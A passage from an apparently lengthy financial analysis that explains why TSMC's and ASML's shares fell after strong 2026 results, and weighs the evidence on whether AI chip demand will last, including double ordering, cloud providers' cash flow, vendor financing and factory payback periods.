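Some commentators blamed TSMC's costs. Chai Huan-hsin, a researcher at CloudExpress Edge Lab, told Wu and LaMattina that prices of chipmaking materials and gases had risen and that the Arizona expansion would be a financial burden. These concerns were reasonable, but TSMC forecast a slightly higher gross margin for the second quarter, at the midpoint of its range.

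The war is a weaker explanation for the fall in Taipei, because bad news from the Middle East should have hurt other Taiwanese shares too. Focus Taiwan's figures for 15 and 20 April imply that every NT$1 change in TSMC's price moved the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, by about 8 points, so the NT$55 fall on 17 April would have cut the index by about 440 points. The index fell by only 328, so the other shares must have added about 110 points, a rise of roughly 0.5%.

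The war did affect TSMC's New York shares. Rao reports that they recovered on 17 April after news of a ceasefire in the Strait of Hormuz. The news came too late for that day's trading in Taipei. ASML rose with the rest of the market.

Rao also suggests that investors were worried about local opposition to data centres in the United States, which had blocked or delayed projects worth between US$64 billion and US$162 billion since May 2024. This opposition could reduce demand for chips in the long run, but it had been building for two years and doesn't explain why the shares fell in mid-April. Rao's employer, Leverage Shares, sells products for betting on the daily movements of both shares, so it has a commercial interest in commentary about them.

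### What a one-day fall can show

A company releases its profit, forecasts and spending plans at almost the same time, so investors react to all of them at once. When reporters then ask dealers why the price moved, the dealers already know which way it went. If TSMC had risen 3% on 16 April, the same record profit and higher forecast would have been a plausible explanation.

Whether a share appears to have risen or fallen can depend on when someone checks the price. On 14 October, the German news agency dpa-AFX published two reports on ASML's third-quarter results. The headline of *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) described the share as falling, while that of *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an* (2026) described it as rising. Both may have been correct when they were written.

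A fall as large as the one after TSMC's results can also happen without any results. On 23 April, the Taipei shares rose as much as NT$85 but closed only NT$30 up, according to FTV News' *台積電發表最新A13製程 鎖定AI高效能運算* (2026). They had dropped NT$55 from their high within a few hours, the same amount they lost on the day after the results.

Comparing a share's movement with the rest of the market is more useful than asking dealers, but it is better at ruling causes out than at confirming them. The comparison makes the war an unlikely cause of TSMC's fall on 17 April. It can't show whether investors were taking profits or were disappointed with the forecast, because both would affect TSMC more than other companies.

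### TSMC's decision on ASML's newest machines

ASML's shares fell again on 22 April, by about 1%, for a reason unrelated to its results. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, had told Bloomberg that TSMC had no plans to buy ASML's high-NA EUV machines through 2029 because they were too expensive. Each machine costs more than US$400 million, according to *ASML Stock Drops After TSMC Says No To Latest Lithography Machines* (Nayar, 2026). Intel is the first company to use them for high-volume production.

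The decision matters more to ASML than a 1% fall in its shares suggests. Ten of the machines would bring in about €3.4 billion, or 9% of the sales ASML expected for 2026. But TSMC still needs many ordinary EUV machines for its new factories, and may need even more if it prints the finest layers in several steps instead of one. TSMC has since said it will start using high-NA machines in 2030, so ASML has probably lost some years of high-NA sales but kept TSMC as a customer.

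TSMC announced a new process, A13, on the same day. According to FTV News, A13 chips will take up 6% less area than those made with A14, and production will start in 2029. TSMC's New York shares rose 5% that day, more than they had lost on 16 April.

### The reactions in July and October

TSMC's New York shares fell after its July and October results too, although both beat expectations.

| | April | July | October |
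|---|---|---|---|
| New forecast for 2026 revenue growth | Above 30% | Slightly above 40% | About 44% |
| TSMC in New York on the day | Down 3.1% | Down | Down 2% |
| Taipei the next day | TSMC down 2.6% | TSMC down 7.3% | Taiex up 0.3% |
| Other shares | Rest of Taipei market up about 0.5% | Index of US-listed chip shares down 4.5% | Samsung and SK Hynix down more than 8% |

TSMC raised its forecast far more in July than in April, yet its shares fell further, which casts doubt on the idea that they fell in April because the increase was too small. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reports that after the July results, analysts raised their estimates of TSMC's revenue and profit for the year. The share price fell anyway, so investors were paying less for each dollar of expected profit.

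One reason may have been TSMC's spending. Its new budget of US$60 billion to US$64 billion was about 16% above the US$53.6 billion that analysts expected, and Qasim and Tyagi say they lowered their forecasts of free cash flow. Revenue from 2-nanometre chips was also about half what they had expected. These were surprises, unlike most of the bad news that commentators cited in April.

Shares across the chip industry were falling at the time. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Hit by AI Spending Worries After Rally* links the falls on 16 July to doubts about whether investment in AI would justify high share prices. An investment executive quoted in Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) said AI shares were "being priced on perfection". Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (2026) reports that the analyst Adam Lin saw nothing wrong with TSMC itself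 and blamed the 7.29% fall in Taipei on fear that investors abroad, especially in South Korea, were selling chip shares to reduce their debts. Foreign institutions sold a record net NT$189 billion of Taiwanese shares that day. Both explanations are plausible, and a fall this widespread can't have been mainly a reaction to TSMC's budget.

ASML's shares, by contrast, rose strongly after its July results, according to *ASML mit exzellenten Zahlen* (2026). ASML (2026) had raised the midpoint of its 2026 sales forecast by 16%, to €44 billion, after a 4% increase in April. Its second-quarter sales were €9.3 billion, above both its own forecast and the €9.1 billion that analysts had expected in April. The weak forecast that seemed to explain April's fall had been too low. ASML did report a record in the third quarter, with sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion, according to *ASML posts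 record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

TSMC's October fall has the clearest cause of the three, and that cause was external. On 14 October, the day before TSMC's results, a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, set off a sell-off in AI shares. The Taiex closed 3.41% lower on 15 October (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 3.41%*, 2026), before TSMC's call began. TSMC's shares then fell 2% in New York, much less than Samsung's or SK Hynix's (Deutscher's *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff*, 2026). The Taiex rose slightly the next day (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 0.3%*, 2026), so the results may even have steadied the market.

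TSMC's shareholders still gained overall despite the falls after its results. Its Taipei share price rose by about 18% between the eve of the April results and the eve of the July ones, from NT$2,085 to NT$2,470. After July's much larger fall, it was still about 10% higher than before the April results.

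## What the results show about the strength of AI demand

TSMC's results show that its customers are paying for more AI chips than ever. It is harder to tell whether that demand will last, because TSMC is several steps away from the people who use AI. It sells to chip designers, whose chips go to cloud providers, and the cloud providers need users to pay for the services that run on those chips.

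The argument from record sales to lasting demand depends on four claims:

1. Customers will use the chips they order, and are not hoarding them or ordering more than they need.
2. Cloud providers can pay for the chips from their earnings and do not depend on debt.
3. People and businesses pay enough for AI to justify the spending.
4. All of this will stay true for as long as a new factory needs to earn back its cost.

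There is good evidence that customers are using most of the chips, but much weaker evidence that AI services will earn enough to pay for them. TSMC can provide little evidence about whether they will.

### How TSMC checks demand

In January, Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan told Wei that investors were worried about an AI bubble and asked what he was hearing from cloud providers. Wei said he was "also very nervous about it", because TSMC was about to invest more than US$50 billion in a year. He had spent three or four months talking to customers and all the cloud providers. According to TSMC, they showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses and financial returns. One said AI had helped its social media business gain users. Wei also checked their finances and concluded that "they are very rich".

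These conversations are only moderate evidence. A cloud provider that wants more chips has a reason to sound confident, and its wealth may come from advertising or online shopping. AI that helps a social network choose which posts to show can be profitable even if chatbots are not.

TSMC has since added physical checks. In July, Wei said it was tracking the progress of data centre buildings and server racks to make sure its chips did not end up in storage (TSMC). By October it was sending its own teams to American sites. It also considered cloud providers' spending plans, finances and power supply, and still estimated that demand exceeded supply, as 박 reports.

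A site visit is better evidence than a conversation because TSMC's staff can see whether a building is finished and has electricity. There was reason to check, since Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in late 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Avdeev (2026), writing for the Russian technology site ServerNews, also mentions a June report that builders had started only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026.

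In April, Wei gave a reason to expect demand to keep growing. According to LSEG, he said AI was moving from answering queries to carrying out commands, which was causing another large increase in its use of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A chatbot might use a few hundred tokens to answer a question, while an agent repairing a program might use hundreds of thousands as it reads dozens of files, runs tests and starts again.

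More tokens require more computing, but not proportionately more chips, because the chips improve too. If a company's token use rose fivefold and it replaced all its chips with ones three times as fast, it would need only about 1.7 times as many chips.

TSMC doesn't seem to base its accelerator forecast on a precise estimate of token use. When Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked in January how much token growth TSMC had assumed in its forecast, Wei said he had tried to understand it but had lost track, because each generation of chips performed two or three times as well as the last.

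### Double ordering and the shortage of 2021

During a shortage, customers can protect themselves by ordering more than they need. A company that needs 100 wafers but expects to receive only 70% of its order will order 143. If every customer does the same, a factory with exactly enough capacity to meet their needs receives orders for 43% more than it can make. It then fills 70% of each order, as the customers expected, so the shortage appears real.

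Double ordering could in principle explain the whole 30% to 50% by which analysts thought demand exceeded supply. The rising requests that 郑 reports from October don't show whether it does, because customers would ask for more chips whether they needed them or only feared missing out.

Orders that TSMC can't fill do not increase its revenue, which counts only what it delivers, but they matter because TSMC might build factories to meet them. Chips that a customer hoards do count as revenue, but they reduce that customer's later orders.

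Both problems arose during the 2021 chip shortage, when the pandemic had increased demand for electronics and car makers were running out of parts. That October, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told *Time* magazine that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products, so someone had to be accumulating them.

| | Revenue (US$ billion) | Growth | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Spending as a share of revenue |
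|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 56.8 | 25% | 30.0 | 53% |
| 2022 | 75.9 | 34% | 36.3 | 48% |
| 2023 | 69.3 | −9% | 30.4 | 44% |
| 2024 | 90.1 | 30% | 29.8 | 33% |

TSMC's sales showed little sign of the coming fall. World smartphone sales had been declining since the second half of 2021 and PC sales since early 2022, yet TSMC's revenue kept reaching new records. In the third quarter of 2022 it grew 36% from a year earlier, about as fast as in the first half of 2026. By the second quarter of 2023 it had dropped 22% from that peak. RTTNews' *tsmc q3 earnings fall* reports a 24.9% decline in third-quarter profit that year.

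TSMC had also believed that the growth would last. In 2021 it announced a plan to invest US$100 billion over three years, which Lu described in January as a response to "structural growth". TSMC used similar language about AI in 2026.

The downturn was short, and TSMC's revenue reached a new record in 2024. But about US$14 billion of that revenue came from AI accelerators. Without them, revenue would have been roughly the same as in 2022, so the rest of the business took about two years to recover.

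Hoarding makes less sense for AI accelerators than it did for many of the chips that were scarce in 2021. A car maker could lose the sale of a whole car because it lacked a part that cost a few dollars, so keeping extra parts was worth the small expense. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a better one usually appears within a year or two, so buyers have a strong incentive to install theirs quickly, although some chips may sit unused until the buildings for them are finished.

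Customers are more likely to be overstating their future needs than stockpiling chips. A customer that asks for too much capacity in 2028 can reduce its request later, but TSMC has to start building now. Wei's refusal to add up his customers' forecasts is a sensible precaution, though nobody outside TSMC can check whether he discounts them enough.

### Whether cloud providers can pay from earnings

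The largest cloud providers can buy a great many chips without borrowing. The table shows operating cash flow and capital spending for three of them in 2025, the latest full year. The last column shows the capital spending they planned at the beginning of 2026.

| US$ billion | Cash from operations, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 140 | 128 | about 200 |
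| Alphabet | 165 | 91 | 175–185 |
| Meta | 116 | 72 | 115–135 |
| **Total** | **420** | **292** | **490–520** |

In 2025, the three companies together spent about 70% of the cash they earned, so they could pay for the boom themselves. Their plans for 2026 exceeded all the cash they earned in 2025. To pay for them without borrowing or using savings, they would need to earn 17% to 24% more cash, and would have nothing left for dividends or share buybacks. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, since Amazon's total includes warehouses.

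These companies had little debt for their size, and a company can reasonably borrow to buy something that will earn money for years, so borrowing doesn't mean that they are in trouble. But a company that borrows must persuade lenders as well as its own managers, so its plans become more sensitive to interest rates and to doubts about AI. In October 2025, Meta sold US$30 billion of bonds. It also arranged for outside investors to finance most of a data centre in Louisiana through a separate company, which kept much of that debt off Meta's accounts.

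Other buyers are less financially secure. The software company Oracle spent slightly more on equipment and buildings than its operations generated in cash in the year to May 2025, then sold US$18 billion of bonds that September. It had reportedly agreed to provide OpenAI with about US$300 billion of computing over five years, or about US$60 billion a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about US$20 billion a year. Oracle's ability to repay its debts therefore depends partly on OpenAI growing quickly enough to pay its bills.

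By October 2026, such worries were affecting share prices across Asia. 박 lists doubts about the returns on AI investment, access to funding and rising interest rates, and calls to slow AI development. TSMC answered that it had already considered its customers' finances. That is reassuring about the richest cloud providers, but Wei gave no figures for the weaker ones, and TSMC does not publish how much of its production ends up with each.

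### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the money for AI chips comes from companies that sell them. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to US$10 billion in the AI company Anthropic, and Microsoft up to US$5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying US$30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, powered by Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD's shares for almost nothing if OpenAI bought enough of AMD's AI chips and other conditions were met.

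A chip designer could invest US$10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on renting servers from a cloud provider. If the provider uses the rent to buy the designer's chips, the designer reports US$10 billion of sales, although no user has paid for anything. TSMC still receives real money for the wafers, and its accounts look the same as if users had paid.

Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent did something similar in the late 1990s, when they lent customers the money to buy their products. Many of those customers failed after 2000, so the lenders lost both the loans and the future sales. Buying shares in an AI company is less dangerous because the company doesn't have to repay the money, but the supplier can still lose its investment and its customer at the same time.

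Defenders of these deals argue that the investor often knows the market well and that the AI companies also have many paying customers. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft was twice the size of the two investments combined, so at least half of the money had to come from elsewhere.

In July, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked whether TSMC would finance the companies at the end of the chain. Wei said TSMC did not make such arrangements. Its accounts also show no sign that it is lending to customers by letting them pay late, since they took an average of 26 days to pay in the first quarter and 28 in the third. If the financing stopped, TSMC would lose orders but have few bad loans.

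### The case that AI investment is a bubble

Sceptics of the AI boom mainly argue that investors can lose money even on a technology that changes the world. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed at the time. The internet later used much of it, but by then many of the companies that had paid for it were bankrupt.

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia made a simple estimate of how much AI must earn. He doubled Nvidia's data centre sales, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled the result to leave the companies that sell AI services a gross margin of 50%.

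Nvidia's data centre sales were about US$194 billion in the year to January 2026, so Cahn's method gives a required revenue of US$775 billion. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about US$20 billion a year and Anthropic's at about US$9 billion, together less than 4% of that amount.

It is reasonable to compare one year's revenue with the full US$775 billion, even though the chips last five years, because cloud providers buy more chips every year. Spread over five years, the US$775 billion comes to US$155 billion a year. But if providers kept spending at the same rate, after five years they would be paying for five sets of chips at once, and the annual total would again be US$775 billion.

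The chips may also wear out or become obsolete sooner than their owners expect. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of exaggerating their profits by spreading the cost of servers over too many years. Equipment worth US$200 billion costs about US$33 billion a year if it lasts six years, but US$67 billion if it lasts three.

Sceptics think competition makes the problem worse, because users can switch to the cheapest model when rivals are almost equally good. If the price of a token fell by 80% and use tripled, data centres would be much busier but revenue would fall by 40%. In October, Wei welcomed the spread of open models, which anyone can download, because he expected them to make AI cheaper and increase demand for chips (张). He may be right about demand for chips, but cheaper AI could hurt the companies that buy them.

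Sceptics also doubt that high spending proves cloud providers expect high returns. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Investing on that basis can be sensible for each company, but if they all do it, they can easily build too much together.

### Replies to the sceptics

The best reply is that AI revenue has been growing fast. OpenAI's annual rate of revenue more than tripled in 2025, from about US$6 billion to US$20 billion, and Anthropic's grew about ninefold. If their combined revenue tripled every year from the end of 2025, it would pass US$775 billion in three years. But few companies have ever grown so quickly at that size, and chip spending is growing too, which raises the revenue needed to support it.

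Cahn's method also compares all of Nvidia's data centre sales with a revenue figure that leaves out much of what AI earns. Meta uses AI to choose advertisements and Google uses it in its search engine, and neither charges users separately for it. Some of the evidence Wei saw in January was of this kind. Outsiders can't easily measure these gains because they don't know what the companies would have earned without AI.

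The end-of-2025 figures also predate most of the growth in agents that Wei described in April. An agent that does a day's work for a company can be worth far more than a chatbot that answers questions, so users may pay much more for it.

The sceptics' argument about old chips is weaker during a shortage. When TSMC can't make enough new accelerators, customers keep using the old ones and owners can charge more for them. If supply caught up with demand, old chips would lose value just as their owners had less reason to buy new ones.

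The gap between AI revenue and spending is large, but it is closing quickly as revenue grows from a low base. These figures don't justify confidence that there will be a crash or that the spending will pay for itself. If the gap doesn't close, the effect on TSMC will depend partly on who loses money. Rich cloud providers could accept poor returns for several years and keep buying chips, while companies that depend on new loans would have to stop much sooner.

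### Whether demand will outlast the cost of a factory

TSMC needs demand to last much longer than its customers need it to. *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of each factory on a possible Texas site at US$20 billion or more. If TSMC started one at the end of 2026, it would be ready in late 2028 or 2029, given normal building times. TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over about five years, judging by its 3-nanometre equipment, so it would still be deducting the cost of the new factory's machines from profit in 2033 or 2034.

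Wei has not made a forecast that far ahead. In July he predicted strong demand only to 2029 or 2030. When Hariharan asked in January how long the good times could last, Wei said AI looked "endless", but he said "I do not know" about whether the chip industry could have three to five good years in a row.

A dip in demand would do the most harm soon after a factory opened. Suppose a US$20 billion factory earns US$6 billion a year after running costs when it is full. It recovers its cost in a little over three years. If it earns half as much, it needs almost seven years, and by then customers may have moved on to newer nodes.

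TSMC nevertheless keeps increasing its commitments. In October it repeated that its capital spending from 2026 to 2028 would be significantly higher than the US$101 billion it spent in the previous three years. The midpoint of its 2026 budget and analysts' average forecast for 2027 already add up to US$137 billion. In early December it announced another large investment in the United States, according to *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026).

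These plans show that TSMC is confident, but it can delay or cancel much of the spending and convert machines from one node to another. 박 reports that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, so a few years of growth in other products could use up a moderate surplus of capacity.

TSMC is also in a stronger position than it was before the last downturn. It spent about half its revenue on factories and equipment in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 35% in 2026. At the end of September it held US$126 billion in cash and securities, about twice its budget for the year. Even in the third quarter of 2023, when orders were weak, it kept 39% of its revenue as profit.

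TSMC's quarterly revenue fell 22% in the downturn of 2022 and 2023. The same percentage fall from the revenue forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 would reduce it to about US$41 billion, slightly more than revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Profit would be lower than in that quarter because depreciation is rising. An AI bust could also be much deeper than the last downturn, since high-performance computing now brings in 68% of revenue.

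### What a supplier's sales can show

TSMC's sales are strong evidence of current orders, because customers have paid for the wafers, usually within a month, and wanted more than TSMC could deliver. But they provide almost no information about the profits of the companies at the end of the supply chain.

| Question | What TSMC can show | What would answer it better |
|---|---|---|
| Are customers buying more AI chips? | Revenue, and how quickly they pay | TSMC's figures are already good evidence |
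| Are the chips in use? | Its own visits to data centres | Computing capacity in operation |
| Can the buyers keep paying? | Wei's account of their finances | Cloud providers' cash flow and debt |
| Do AI services make a profit? | Almost nothing | Revenue from users, minus all running costs and depreciation |

TSMC's record profit should do little to change anyone's mind about whether AI spending is a bubble, because both sides of that debate expected record orders in 2026. Cloud providers would buy many chips if AI earned enough to pay for the data centres, but they would also do so if they were building too much, until they stopped.

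A supplier's results can change quickly, as happened to Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet. In the quarter that ended in October 2000, its revenue was 66% higher than a year earlier. Two quarters later, revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, and Cisco wrote off more than US$2 billion of inventory it no longer expected to sell.

A downturn in AI would probably take time to reduce TSMC's revenue. AI companies would first struggle to raise money or find enough paying users, and cloud providers would then scale back their plans for the following year. Chip designers would order fewer wafers from TSMC as a result, but its revenue would fall only after it had worked through its backlog of orders.

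TSMC's spending plans may change before its revenue does. In October 2022 it cut its budget for the year to about US$36 billion on the same day it reported record quarterly revenue. It had set that budget at US$40 billion to US$44 billion only nine months earlier, so investors had little warning even from its plans. In October 2026 it left its budget unchanged, which suggests it had not yet seen customers reduce their demand.
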